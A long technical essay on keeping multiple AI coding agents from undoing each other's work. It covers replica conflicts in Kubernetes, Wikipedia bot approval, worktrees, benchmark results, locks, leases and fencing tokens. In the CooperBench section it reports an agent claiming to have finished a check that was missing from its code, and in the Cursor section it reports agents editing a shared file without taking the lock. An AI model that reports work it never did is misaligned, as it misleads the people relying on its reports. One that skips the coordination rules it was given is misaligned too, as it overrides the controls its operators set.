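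That assumption is reasonable for conflicts of timing, but it doesn't address conflicts between instructions. Suppose one controller must keep two copies of a program running and another must keep five. The property cannot hold for both, because the system would eventually have to stay at both two copies and five. Proving each controller correct on its own therefore doesn't show that they are compatible.

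Such conflicts over the number of copies, or replicas, are common. An autoscaler adds replicas when a service is busy, while a deployment tool resets the service to match the settings in a code repository. In an example from Flux's *Selective drift correction with ignore rules* (2026), the repository specifies two replicas and the autoscaler sets five, so the deployment tool removes the extra ones every time it checks. Red Hat's *Failure creating minimum HPA replicas via Argo CD in RHOCP 4* documents a case in which the deployment tool kept resetting the count to one while the autoscaler required at least two, so the system created and terminated replicas in an endless cycle.

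A compatibility test could miss the conflict in Flux's example if load were light and the autoscaler also set the count to two replicas. The test has to cover the conditions that change what each agent tries to do, such as heavy load.

*Kivi* (Liu, Lim et al., 2024) checks several Kubernetes controllers together before deployment, using simplified models of them and trying every possible order of their steps. One conflict it found involved three controllers. The scheduler, which assigns replicas to machines, treated a rule about spreading them evenly as a preference, while the descheduler, which removes badly placed replicas, enforced the same rule strictly. Each time the descheduler removed a replica, the deployment controller created a replacement and the scheduler placed it where the descheduler would remove it again.

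Another case shows that compatibility can depend on the size of the task. Two machines were in zone 1 and one was in zone 2. One rule allowed the number of replicas on any two machines to differ by at most one, and another set the same limit for the two zones. Five replicas could satisfy both rules, with three in zone 1 and two in zone 2. Six could not, because the first rule required two on each machine, which put four in zone 1 and two in zone 2.

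Three machines and six replicas were always enough to reproduce the failures that Liu and colleagues tested. Kivi checked most cases within 100 seconds and all of them within 25 minutes. The team acknowledges that a clean result at small scale does not guarantee that larger systems are safe. Nobody can list every possible step of a language-model agent in this way, but the small-scale failures suggest that a small sample project is a good place to start a compatibility test.

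### Recording who controls each setting

Kubernetes can also record which program manages each field (setting) of an object. With this feature, called server-side apply, a program submits its name and only the fields it needs to set. According to Kubernetes' *Server-Side Apply*, the server rejects the change if it would alter a field that another program manages. The program can then force its own value and take over the field, stop managing the field, or adopt the current value and share control of the field.

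The usual solution for the replica count is to let the autoscaler manage it. Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* recommends removing the count from the deployment files. Removing it too early can cut the service to a single replica, because Kubernetes defaults to one if no program manages the field. The simplest safe method is to wait until the autoscaler has changed the count and the server reports a conflict, and then remove the count from the files.

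Field ownership works well when programs need to change different fields but overwrite the whole object. Strimzi, a tool for running the Kafka messaging system on Kubernetes, had such a conflict with another tool, Kyverno (Strimzi, 2026). Kyverno added a note to every object, and Strimzi deleted the note whenever it rebuilt an object, which could start an update loop. With server-side apply, Strimzi changes only its own fields and leaves other tools' notes in place.

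Field ownership reveals when two programs want different values for the same field, but it doesn't resolve the conflict. When another program changes one of Strimzi's fields, Strimzi logs a warning and forces its own value back. Kubernetes recommends that controllers always force changes to objects they manage, since they may have no way to resolve a conflict. If two controllers follow this advice but want different values for the same field, they will keep overwriting each other.

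Kubernetes' *Server Side Apply Is Great And You Should Be Using It* (2022) makes an exception for deployment tools, which can change almost anything and so may conflict with any controller. It urges developers to make these tools report conflicts to people, partly because the tools can't distinguish an engineer's emergency fix from an accidental change.

Before AI agents run, developers can list the settings that each agent must control and look for any that appear on more than one list. This is harder for code and documents, which don't divide neatly into fields.

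### Wikipedia's approval of each bot task

On English Wikipedia, people check whether a new bot's task is compatible with existing rules and bots. The Bot Approvals Group includes bot developers and other editors. Geiger and Halfaker explain that a bot may not edit articles until the group has approved a specific, well-defined task. Any editor can raise concerns, and the group will not approve the bot if its operator doesn't address them.

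Each approval covers one task rather than everything the bot might do. Addbot's removal of redundant language links was the 32nd task its operator had submitted for it. The application described how Addbot would look up each article in Wikidata and which links it would then delete. The group discussed and approved the application within two days, and the operator also obtained approval from other language editions.

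This kind of review can uncover a conflict with a guideline or bot that the developer didn't know about. It doesn't catch every conflict, and Mathbot and FrescoBot still reverted each other for two and a half years. So even after approval, the group can withdraw its permission if an operator ignores complaints, and any administrator can block a bot that malfunctions or goes beyond its approved task.

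Two days would be too long to wait before every request to a language-model agent. A similar review is more practical for standing instructions, such as those of an agent that checks a database every hour. Developers should also repeat the compatibility test when they change those instructions or switch to a new model.

### When the instructions are in prose

Two agents can have the same written instruction and still disagree. Geiger and Halfaker give the example of two bot developers who both want to remove images that lack a properly formatted copyright justification, but disagree about the proper format. Language models may likewise interpret a phrase such as "properly formatted" differently, so comparing their prompts would not reveal the conflict.

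The states an agent accepts are usually not written down, and they can vary between runs. Acceptance is more accurately described as the probability that an agent will leave a given state alone. If three agents each do so 95% of the time, independently of one another, all three will leave it alone in about 86% of rounds, and at least one will edit it about once every seven rounds. An edit does little harm if the other agents accept the new version, but it can also restart a loop that had stopped.

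How an agent applies an instruction can also depend on what else it sees. An agent told to keep a document concise might accept two pages when it works alone, but shorten them after seeing another agent's one-page version. The test should therefore give agents the same notes, messages and neighbouring files they will see in normal use.

A contradiction within a single specification can also cause a loop. Bondarchuk's *I Let Agents Write My Code* describes a system in which OpenAI's Codex wrote code, GitHub Copilot reviewed it, and Claude decided whether to send it back. Two sections of the specification disagreed about where a piece of logic belonged. Codex followed the behaviour section, and Copilot objected that the code violated the architecture section. Codex then followed the architecture section, and Copilot objected that the required behaviour was missing. This went on for four rounds.

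Bondarchuk added another model call after each review to read the full history and judge whether the work was going in circles. That call identified the likely contradiction, which took two minutes to fix, and the next attempt succeeded. A test before deployment could have found the same problem by giving the reviewer two versions of the code, one written to follow each section. The reviewer would probably have rejected both, which would have suggested that no version could satisfy it.

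Even a consistent specification can lead to repeated edits if the reviewer has no clear standard for what is good enough. In the same system, Claude sent code back for any comment, even one about a variable name or a blank line. One task went through four rounds of 8–10 minutes each, and the final version differed from the first only by a renamed variable and a blank line. Bondarchuk then told Claude to send code back only for serious problems and to list minor ones in the pull request, and the number of rounds dropped immediately.

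## Dividing the work and announcing plans so that edits do not collide

Agents with compatible instructions can still overwrite each other's changes or act on outdated information. The easiest way to prevent this is to have them edit different material, since an agent can't revert something it never edits. But someone has to divide the work before the agents start, and some work doesn't divide cleanly.

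### Ways to divide the work

The simplest method is to give each agent its own files. If one agent writes the login page and another writes the search page, neither can erase the other's work. This fails when two tasks require changes to the same file. For example, both agents may need to add a line to the same list of pages.

Agents can also work on separate copies. In Git, the usual version-control system for code, a *branch* is a separate line of changes, and a *worktree* is a folder for editing one branch. An agent in its own worktree never sees another's half-finished edits. When the agents finish, Git merges their branches, automatically combining changes to different parts of a file. If both branches changed the same lines, Git reports a *merge conflict*, which someone has to resolve. Worktrees therefore only postpone collisions, but a merge conflict is visible, unlike a lost update.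 Yang and colleagues describe this as gaining isolation in exchange for extra merging work.

For agents that run indefinitely, developers can declare an owner for each file, much as Kubernetes records an owner for each setting, and require other agents to ask the owner for changes. This would stop the revert war over the timeout, although someone would still have to decide which value is right. Worktrees would not help, because each agent would keep merging its own value.

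When code from two tasks has to work together, developers can define the interface between them before work starts. An interface is what other code relies on, such as a function's name, its inputs and the type of its result. *The Specification Gap* (2026) describes two agents that wrote parts of one program without a shared specification. One stored students, courses and scores as lists, and the other as dictionaries. A third agent then merged the two versions. The merged program passed 30 of 31 tests when the agent had the full specification, but only 2 when it had just an accurate report of the conflicts, probably because the report did not indicate which type was correct.

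### How often agents' changes conflict

*AgenticFlict* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) simulated merging 107,026 pull requests by five coding agents into their target projects. About 27.7% had merge conflicts, with rates ranging from 15% for GitHub Copilot to 32% for OpenAI's Codex. The sample excludes pull requests that had already been merged, so the rate for all pull requests is probably lower. The conflict rate was about 10% in a group of pull requests with a median of 2 changed lines, and nearly 30% in a group with a median of 25. The lower rate for small changes is a reason to give agents small tasks and merge their work often.

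Those figures measure conflicts with a project's main code, which people may have changed. In *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026) measured conflicts between agents by taking one pair of agent pull requests that were open at the same time from each of 747 projects and trying to merge the two. Among the pairs they could test, 19.8% of those from the same product, such as Codex, conflicted, compared with 41.7% of those from different products. At the lower rate, if each pair conflicted independently, four pull requests open at once would have a 73% chance of at least one conflict.

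In about 27% of the conflicts, one agent had deleted a file that the other had changed, and in another 15%, both had created the same file with different contents. Assigning each file to one agent beforehand would prevent both kinds of conflict.

### What separate worktrees gain

*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) tested worktrees in a system called CAID. A manager agent works out how the parts of a project depend on each other and assigns tasks to several engineer agents. Each engineer works in its own worktree and runs tests before submitting its changes. The manager then merges them. If a merge causes a conflict, the engineer that submitted the changes updates its copy and resolves the conflict.

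For comparison, the researchers also had the engineers share one folder, and the manager told them to stay out of each other's files. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one benchmark, PaperBench, agents reproduce the code behind a research paper, and another model scores the result. In the other, Commit0-Lite, they write Python libraries that must pass existing tests.

| Benchmark | One agent | Several agents, shared folder | Several agents, worktrees |
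|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | 57.2% | 55.5% | 63.3% |
| Commit0-Lite | 53.1% | 56.1% | 59.1% |

The libraries in Commit0-Lite already have a file structure, so the manager could divide the work sensibly, and even agents sharing a folder did better than a single agent. On PaperBench, the manager had to invent the structure, and agents sharing a folder did worse than a single agent. Worktrees gave the best results on both benchmarks.

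On PaperBench, CAID took 15% longer than a single agent and cost about twice as much. On Commit0-Lite, it took more than twice as long and cost four times as much. The extra spending alone doesn't explain its better scores, since doubling a single agent's step limit gained little and sometimes lowered its score.

Scores on Commit0-Lite rose when the number of engineer agents went from two to four, but fell when it reached eight. The choice of tasks also mattered, since a division that prevents collisions can still leave out the most important work. In two attempts at the same library, the team passed 34.3% of tests in one and only 8.7% in the other, where the manager never assigned anyone a file that much of the library depended on.

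### Claiming tasks in the C compiler project

In Anthropic's C compiler project, published in February 2026, 16 agents divided the work without a manager. Each agent had its own copy of the code. To claim a task, an agent added a text file named after it, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, Git rejected the second claim, and that agent had to choose another task. After finishing, an agent merged the others' changes into its copy, uploaded the result and deleted its claim. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could resolve them. In nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, they wrote a 100,000-line compiler.

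Claim files worked well while there were many separate failing tests, because each agent could take a different one. Once the agents' compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent worked on compiling a different open-source program. On the Linux kernel, however, the agents overwrote one another's fixes for the same bug. Claim files were little help there because nobody could tell in advance which parts of the kernel would reveal different bugs.

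Carlini solved this with GCC, a compiler known to work. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the cause was among the files compiled by the agents' compiler. Recompiling some of those with GCC narrowed the search. This let the agents fix different bugs in different files at the same time. Some bugs appeared only when the agents' compiler compiled both files in a particular pair, so the agents also had to search for such pairs.

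GCC made it possible to divide the work because it could stand in for any part of the unfinished compiler. Other projects can sometimes use an older version of a program or a simple substitute for a missing component. Many tasks have no such stand-in, and for those it may be better to give the whole task to one agent.

### Whether announcing plans helps

Agents working on overlapping code can tell each other what they intend to do. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Each task gives two agents different features to add to the same code. The researchers wrote joint solutions to check that the features were compatible. The agents work on separate copies and can message each other at any time. They succeed if their merged code passes the tests for both features.

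Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that wrote both features. On a subset of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

Messages reduced merge conflicts for most models but did not significantly improve success, even though agents spent up to 20% of their steps on them. Early plans were the most useful. Merge conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs in which an agent announced a plan in its first turn, and in 51.5% of other runs. Agents that avoided conflicts also mentioned specific files and line numbers more often. These are correlations, so the plans may not have caused the whole difference, but the pattern held at seven of eight difficulty levels.

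Agreeing on who edits which lines doesn't ensure that the edits will work together. In one case, two agents divided the lines successfully but never discussed what values their code should use. Khatua and colleagues also reviewed 50 failures by hand. In 42%, an agent had heard its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code would not exist. In another 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. One agent announced a check at lines 100–104 and later reported that it was finished. The merged code did not contain the check, and a partner working on a separate copy could not have noticed that it was missing.

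Newer models have narrowed the gap between paired and single agents. In a rerun with GPT-5.5, CooperBench (2026) found that pairs sharing their work through Git passed 51% of tasks, compared with 56% for a single agent. In 32% of the tasks, both agents submitted identical code because they had copied each other's work until only one feature was left.

Teams with a lead agent, a shared task list and a shared scratchpad for notes scored 61%, better than a single agent. The list and scratchpad both seem to matter, since on a smaller set of tasks such teams passed 31 of 50, but only 20 of 48 without the list and 15 of 46 without the scratchpad. Unlike a message, a shared page is still there when an agent needs to check what its partner is doing.

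Flaws in the benchmark caused some of the failures. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Relic* that 183 of the 652 tasks had flawed specifications or tests. In one case, the instructions named a parameter `compress` and the tests called it `compression`. Excluding these tasks raised the GPT-5.5 results to 59.1% for pairs and 66.3% for a single agent, so pairs still did worse.

Du and colleagues' system, Relic, closed the gap between pairs of agents and a single agent. Its agents turn recurring problems into rules, such as a required review for interface changes, and the software enforces them. On 47 tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, pairs using Relic passed 28, a single agent passed 26 and ordinary pairs passed 13, so two agents working together do not necessarily do worse than one.

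### Declaring edits in advance

A stricter approach is to make agents declare their edits and check the declarations for overlap. *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) tested this on 30 pairs of features from CooperBench, three times each. A planning model listed the code regions each feature would need to change. If the two lists overlapped, the agents worked one after the other.

This prevented interference and raised success from 23.3% to 50.0%. Running every pair in sequence also achieved 50.0%, and the declarations saved almost no time by comparison, because the lists overlapped so often that 96.7% of the runs were sequential.

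A more flexible version reserved only the edits that the planner considered certain and let agents claim possible ones later. It allowed far more parallel work, but 46 of 90 runs stopped because an agent tried to edit code that nobody had declared. In 45 of these cases, the declaration included the right file but the wrong part of it. Planners can apparently predict which files an agent will change much better than which parts of those files. Reserving whole files would avoid most of these failures, but more reservations would overlap.

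Agents seem to respect simple boundaries. In a small test in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026), none of five agents edited another agent's file. They put their new code in separate files instead.

### Changes that merge cleanly but still clash

Git compares text, so it can't detect that two changes are incompatible in meaning. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives the example of a service that looks up prices in a database. One agent adds a cache, which keeps recent prices in memory, and makes the existing update function remove any changed price from it. Another agent adds a bulk update that writes directly to the database. Both changes work alone and merge without conflict. But if a bulk update lowers a product's price from 100 to 80, the service may keep reporting the cached 100.

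To detect such clashes, Xia and colleagues run the same tests on each change separately and on the two combined. Let $F_A$ and $F_B$ be the sets of tests that fail with each change alone, and $F_{AB}$ the set that fail with both. The number of failures caused by the combination is

$$\Delta = |F_{AB} \setminus (F_A \cup F_B)|.$$

Using the same tests before and after a merge is essential. At first, the researchers tested each change only on its own task, so some existing faults seemed to come from the merge. After correcting this, they found a clash in only 1 of 834 runs on pairs of real pull requests. These pull requests had already passed human review, which had probably removed most incompatibilities. In tasks designed to cause clashes, where one change altered a function that the other agent's code had to use, 105 of 108 runs failed. Neither figure measures how common such clashes are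 in everyday work.

A short message describing the other change rescued 89 of the 108 runs. The message was accurate and described a finished change, but agents working in parallel can often share only a plan.

Vague warnings are much less useful. In another of Muku's tests, one agent replaced an invoice amount in dollars with a new field in cents, while a second agent wrote code to add up invoices. The merged code failed in all 15 runs without coordination, and in all 15 when the second agent was told only that a teammate might be editing the file. It worked in all 15 when the second agent learned the exact change before starting and the field change merged first. The successful version differed in timing and detail, so it's unclear from this test which mattered more.

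### Protecting what an agent has read

Agents that edit separate areas can still rely on stale views of each other's work. Let $W_i$ be the material that agent $i$ changes and $R_i$ the material it reads and relies on. Giving two agents separate files to edit ensures that $W_1 \cap W_2 = \varnothing$. To prevent stale views, neither agent may change what the other relies on, so $W_1 \cap R_2$ and $W_2 \cap R_1$ must also be empty.

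The two agents that copy a name from each other's file break this rule, and worktrees would not fix the problem. One branch would change foo to bar in the first file, the other would change bar to foo in the second, and Git would merge both without reporting a conflict, even though the names still would not match.

Fully separating agents' work is rarely practical for code, because agents read many files to understand a project. Developers can more realistically protect the few files that many tasks rely on, such as shared interfaces and settings. They can finish changes to these files before other work starts, or assign the files to one agent and have the others wait.

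Agents do not reliably recover by themselves from an outdated view of the code. *SyncMind* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 300 cases from 21 projects. In each case, one function was an older version that no longer fitted the rest of the code, and the agent had 30 turns to find and fix the problem. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, succeeded in 28% of cases. Current models are much stronger and would probably do better. The agents could also ask a simulated colleague who knew what had changed. This generally helped a little, but they used fewer than 5% of their turns to ask.

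Checking after each change to shared code helps only if the checks cover what other parts of the code rely on. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) examined teams in which a main agent built software with parallel subagents. After edits to shared code, 197 tests that had passed began to fail, and 108 of them never passed again. The main agent rechecked nearly every such edit, but mostly with inputs it had stored earlier. Over half of the lost tests began to fail in periods when a broad recheck had found no difference.

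### Recording the reason for a change

Even if agents never work at the same time, one may undo an earlier change if the reason for it was not recorded. Suppose an agent raises a timeout from 30 to 60 seconds because a monthly report takes 45. A month later, another agent has to make the service respond faster and lowers the unusually long timeout to 30. A comment beside the setting could prevent this: "Monthly report takes 45 seconds; check its running time before lowering this."

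The usual records seldom contain such reasons. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026) examined the messages attached to 277 sets of changes. On average, a message mentioned only 63% of the kinds of change made, and messages usually described what a change did rather than why. *Lore* (2026) points out that agents' messages tend to summarise the edit, which a later agent can already see in the code. It proposes using the messages to record reasons and constraints instead.

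Some evidence suggests that later agents use recorded decisions. Muku built a project with two equivalent login systems, and nothing in the code showed which one the team had approved. Agents in new sessions chose the wrong system every time when the decision wasn't recorded, and never when it was. The result was the same for a strong model and a weak one, with five runs each. But the experiment didn't test whether recording the reason for an edit would stop agents from reverting it.

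The comment should be beside the code or setting, because an agent in a new session will probably read the file but may not look through its history. It should also include something the agent can check, such as the report's running time. Otherwise, the comment may go out of date and lead agents to keep a value that nobody needs any more. A comment can't settle a conflict between instructions.

Where possible, developers should turn the reason into a rule that software enforces. Du and colleagues gave new agents working rules learned on earlier projects. The agents passed 25.4% of tests without the rules, 34.6% when they could read the rules and 41.2% when software also enforced them. For the timeout, a test could run the monthly report and reject any setting that makes the report fail. An agent that lowered the value without reading the comment would then learn of the problem before its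 change reached the live service.

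## Using locks and leases

Some tasks need the same files, and an announced plan doesn't stop another agent from editing them. A *lock* prevents this by giving one agent the exclusive right to change something and making the others wait until that agent releases the lock. An agent that locks a file before reading it, and keeps the lock until it has written, can't overwrite another agent's change or act on a stale view of that file. Databases have used locks for decades but usually hold them for milliseconds, whereas an agent may hold one for minutes or forget to release it.

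### Exclusive and shared locks

Agents that only read a file don't disturb each other, so many systems offer two kinds of lock. Any number of agents can hold a *shared lock* on a file at once, and none can change the file while they do. Only one agent at a time can hold an *exclusive lock*, and no other agent can read or change the file while it does.

Locking each file only while reading or writing it isn't enough. In the earlier example, two files must contain the same name, but the first contains foo and the second contains bar. Agent 1 locks the second file, reads bar and releases the lock. Agent 2 locks the first file, reads foo and releases the lock. Agent 1 then locks the first file and writes bar, and Agent 2 locks the second file and writes foo. The names have swapped, even though both agents held the right lock at every step.

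*Two-phase locking* prevents this. Once an agent has released a lock, it may not acquire another. In the version that Lyu and colleagues describe, an agent takes a shared lock before each read and an exclusive lock before each write, and keeps all its locks until it finishes its task.

The result is serializable, meaning the outcome is the same as if the agents had run one after another, in the order in which they finished. If agent B needs to use something in a way that conflicts with agent A's use of it, B has to wait until A has finished, so A finishes first. B can't also come before A somewhere else, because then B would have finished first.

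### How a circle of waiting forms

Two-phase locking stops the agents in the two-file example from swapping the names, but it can turn their livelock into a deadlock. Agent 1 reads the second file and keeps a shared lock on it. Agent 2 does the same with the first file. Agent 1 now needs an exclusive lock on the first file, so it waits for agent 2, which is waiting for agent 1 to release the second file.

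The faulty software image described earlier could lead to the same problem. Agent A lists the services on the cluster, which gives it a shared lock on the list. Agent B reads the image of the service it has to copy. B can't add its copy to the list until A finishes, and A can't repair the service until B finishes. The locks prevent the bad copy, but neither agent completes its task.

A system can break a deadlock by cancelling one of the agents and releasing its locks. If the system cancels B here, only B's reasoning is lost, because B hasn't written anything. But if it cancels A after A has repaired two services, those repairs are already live. Lyu and colleagues point out that a database can roll back a cancelled transaction, but a running cluster has no general way to undo a cancelled agent's changes. They found that deadlocks were routine, with 0.81 per trial.

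A better approach is to prevent the circle by numbering the locks and making every agent acquire them in increasing order. Suppose $k$ agents wait in a circle, and agent $i$ waits for lock $w_i$, which the next agent holds. That next agent is waiting for $w_{i+1}$, which must have a higher number than any lock it already holds, so $w_i < w_{i+1}$. Going round the circle gives

$$w_1 < w_2 < \dots < w_k < w_1,$$

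which is impossible. In the two-file example, both agents would have to lock the first file first, so one would wait at the start and the other would finish.

A program that always needs the same locks can easily acquire them in a fixed order. But language-model agents search whole repositories and find out which locks they need as they go. If an agent holds lock 7 and discovers that it needs lock 3, it has to release lock 7, acquire lock 3 and then lock 7, and read everything again.

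Numbering doesn't help when two agents hold shared locks on the same file and both decide to edit it, because each needs an exclusive lock and waits for the other to release its shared lock. This is likely with coding agents, which normally read a file before they change it. *Preventing Race Condition in Multi-Agent Programming* (2026) proposes locking related regions of code and refusing a write lock on anything another agent has read. Under that rule, two agents that had read the same function could block each other. An agent that might edit a file should therefore take the exclusive lock before reading it.

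### When a lease expires too early

If an agent crashes while it holds a lock, the others could wait forever. A *lease* avoids this because it expires after a set time. Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed the idea in *Leases* for computers that keep local copies of shared files. A short lease limits the delay after a crash, while a long one needs fewer renewals. They judged about 10 seconds to be a good choice for the system they measured, and expected 10 to 30 seconds to be adequate for future networks with longer delays.

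An agent can easily take longer than that to decide what to write. If its lease expires while it is still reasoning, another agent can take over, and the first may then write without knowing that it has lost the lease. Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, explains how to stop the late write with a *fencing token*, a number that goes up each time someone acquires the lease. With two agents and a settings file, it works like this:

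1. Agent 1 acquires a five-minute lease and receives token 33. It reads the file and starts reasoning.
2. Five minutes pass, and the lease expires.
3. Agent 2 acquires the lease, receives token 34 and reads the file.
4. Agent 2 writes its change and sends token 34 with it. The storage system records 34 as the highest token it has seen.
5. Agent 1 finishes reasoning and sends its own change with token 33. The storage system rejects it because 33 is lower than 34.

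A gap remains between steps 3 and 4. If agent 1's write arrives then, the storage system has not yet received token 34, so it accepts the write and agent 2's view becomes stale. Kleppmann recommends using tokens for every access to the protected resource. The storage system would then record token 34 when agent 2 reads, which would close the gap.

Agent 1 can't solve the problem by checking its lease just before it writes, because the lease may expire between the check and the write. Kleppmann gives examples of ordinary programs that paused for minutes while clearing memory, and of a fault at GitHub that delayed network messages by about 90 seconds. Even without a fault, there is a delay if an agent checks the lease with one tool call and writes with the next, because the model has to run in between.

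Google's lock service, Chubby, offered a similar token. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) also describes a fallback for storage systems that can't check tokens. If a lock's holder fails or loses contact, Chubby can keep the lock unavailable for up to a minute so that late messages have time to arrive. This delay is less useful for agents, which can spend more than a minute reasoning before they send a write.

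Kleppmann distinguishes locks that prevent duplicated work from locks that prevent corrupted data, and only the second kind needs fencing tokens. The task files in the C compiler project mainly prevented duplicated work, so a lock failure would usually have just wasted some effort. A lock on a live database should use fencing tokens because it has to prevent lost or inconsistent data.

### How long a lease should last

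A lease has to last longer than the agent's reasoning, but the longest Claude Code turns in Anthropic's figures took over 45 minutes. If an agent crashed just after taking a fixed lease of that length, other agents could have to wait that long for it to expire.

Leases should be short and renewed automatically. Chubby's software renewed its leases in the background, extending them by 12 seconds at a time unless the service was overloaded. For agents, the program that runs the model should handle renewals, because the model can't call a tool while it is generating text. If a one-minute lease is renewed every 20 seconds, a crashed agent blocks the others for at most a minute.

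Automatic renewal shows only that the program is running, and the agent may still be stuck in a loop. Developers should therefore also limit the total time an agent can hold a lease, based on how long similar tasks have taken.

A healthy task can also lose its lease by failing to renew it. *LeaseGuard* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that uses leases to protect files, processes and other resources from agents working on new tasks. When a healthy task missed a renewal, the system allowed another task to displace it. A fencing token would reject a late write from the displaced task, but wouldn't save its work. The paper recommends making renewals reliable or checking that the holder has stopped before displacing it.

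### Cursor's trial with twenty agents

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tried locks while developing a system for large coding projects. The agents had equal roles and coordinated through a shared file. Each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock on the file was meant to stop two agents from claiming the same task.

Wilson Lin reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) that the trial failed. Some agents held the lock for too long or never released it. Others crashed while holding it, tried to acquire it when they already had it, or changed the file without it. Lin wrote in *Towards self-driving codebases* (February 2026) that "more prompting didn't help". Cursor also gave agents a tool for waiting until another agent had finished, but they rarely used it.

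Even when the lock worked correctly, it was a bottleneck. Twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three according to the first account, and one to three according to the second, and they spent most of their time waiting. Both accounts briefly describe a development project rather than a controlled experiment, but such a slowdown can be explained with simple arithmetic.

Suppose an agent working alone needs time $T$ for a task and holds the lock for a share $s$ of that time. Each task occupies the lock for $sT$, and only one agent can hold it at once, so a group of any size can complete at most $1/s$ tasks in time $T$. If $s = 0.4$, for example, the group can't complete tasks faster than 2.5 agents working without interference. Cursor did not publish its value of $s$.

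Twenty agents can work at full speed only if $s$ is at most 5%. In a task of 4.3 minutes, the average length of a request in *TraceLab*, that is about 13 seconds. An agent that reasons while it holds the lock will often exceed this. An agent that chooses a task first, then takes the lock for one second to record its claim, holds the lock for about 0.4% of its time. But another agent may have claimed the task in the meantime, so the agent has to check that the task is still free once it has the lock.

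Locking smaller units also raises the limit. If agents spread their work evenly over ten separate locks and each task needs only one of them, the limit rises from 2.5 agents to 25. But tasks that need several locks can deadlock, so acquiring locks in a fixed order matters more when the locks are small.

Some of the tools agents use have their own locks, which are easy to overlook. Lin found that many agents were running the same Git command at once and getting in each other's way. Git and Cargo, a tool for building programs, both use shared locks that their designers probably did not intend for hundreds of simultaneous users.

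Yang and colleagues argue more generally that locks block other agents unacceptably when the model takes seconds or minutes to respond. The delay depends on how long each agent holds a lock. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Khan (2026) proved that a locking system prevents writes based on outdated reads. In tests, the system used up to 1.6 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times as many with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each operation in Khan's setup consists of one read, one period of generation and one write. That is much shorter than a whole coding task, so the results don't rule out the severe delays that Cursor saw.

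### Whether agents avoid deadlock by themselves

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests language models on the dining philosophers problem, a classic example of deadlock. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs the forks on both sides to eat. On each turn, a philosopher can pick up the left fork, pick up the right fork, put down its forks or wait. It sees only its own state and whether the forks beside it are free. If all five pick up the fork on the same side, each holds one fork and waits for a neighbour to put down the other.

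The benchmark measures deadlock rather than revert wars, and newer models have replaced the ones it tested. Each model played 20 or 30 episodes of up to 30 turns. The table shows results from episodes without messages between players.

| Player | Deadlock, all choosing at once | 95% interval | Meals per turn, all at once | Deadlock, taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 11–47% | 0.45 | 0% |
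| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 34–74% | 0.46 | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70.0% | 48–86% | 0.44 | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 59–88% | 0.27 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% | 74–97% | 0.15 | 0% |
| Random choices | 13.3% | 5–30% | 0.30 | 0% |

When all five players chose at once, every model deadlocked more often than random play, although GPT-5.2's interval overlaps with random play. The models tended to reason alike and therefore act alike. In one episode with three players, all using GPT-5.2, each decided to follow a consistent order and picked up its right fork first. This differs from the numbering rule because "right" means a different fork for each player. To prevent a circle of players waiting for each other, they all have to follow the same numbered order of forks, or some have to pick up their left fork first.

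The rates may overstate how often agents would stay stuck. An episode ended as soon as every player held one fork, so no player could put one down. The later version of the paper also counts timeouts as deadlocks, which matters for Claude and Grok because they often failed even when players took turns. Hasan and BusiReddyGari attribute those failures to the two models' tendency to wait, and don't take them as evidence of weaker reasoning.

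They then changed the instructions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that had deadlocked most often:

| Change | Deadlock | Meals per turn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages | 86.7% | 0.14 |
| Memory of the last three turns | 85.0% | 0.15 |
| Advice to predict what neighbours will do | 5.0% | 0.59 |
| Advice to wait a turn or two at times | 0% | 0.28 |
| Three rounds of messages before acting | 0% | 0.56 |
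| Even-numbered players start with the right fork, odd-numbered with the left | 0% | 0.73 |

Each successful change was tested in only 20 episodes, so a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%. Of these conditions, the ordering rule produced by far the most meals but shared them least fairly. An ordering rule can prevent deadlock and still leave some agents waiting much longer than others.

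The first version of the paper, from February 2026, tested only GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok. It concluded that language models are fundamentally limited in coordinating simultaneous decisions, and that communication did not solve the problem. With one message per turn, GPT-5.2's deadlock rate rose from 25% to 65%. Messages arrived a turn late, and players did what they had announced only 29% of the time.

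The second explanation is that the protocol, meaning the rules for when agents act and what they agree on beforehand, causes the deadlocks. This is more convincing because the same model's deadlock rate fell from 90% to 0% when only those rules changed. Group size also mattered. With ten players and the original instructions, Gemini deadlocked in only 10% of episodes, since a complete circle then requires ten matching choices. But the successful rules were tested on only one model, so they may not work as well for others.

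### Enforcing locks in the agents' tools

In DPBench, telling the players to follow the ordering rule was enough, whereas Cursor's prompts failed. One likely reason is that the software in DPBench controlled the forks. A player could choose badly, but it couldn't take a fork that another player held or keep its forks after eating. Cursor's agents had to acquire and release the lock themselves, and they could change the file without it.

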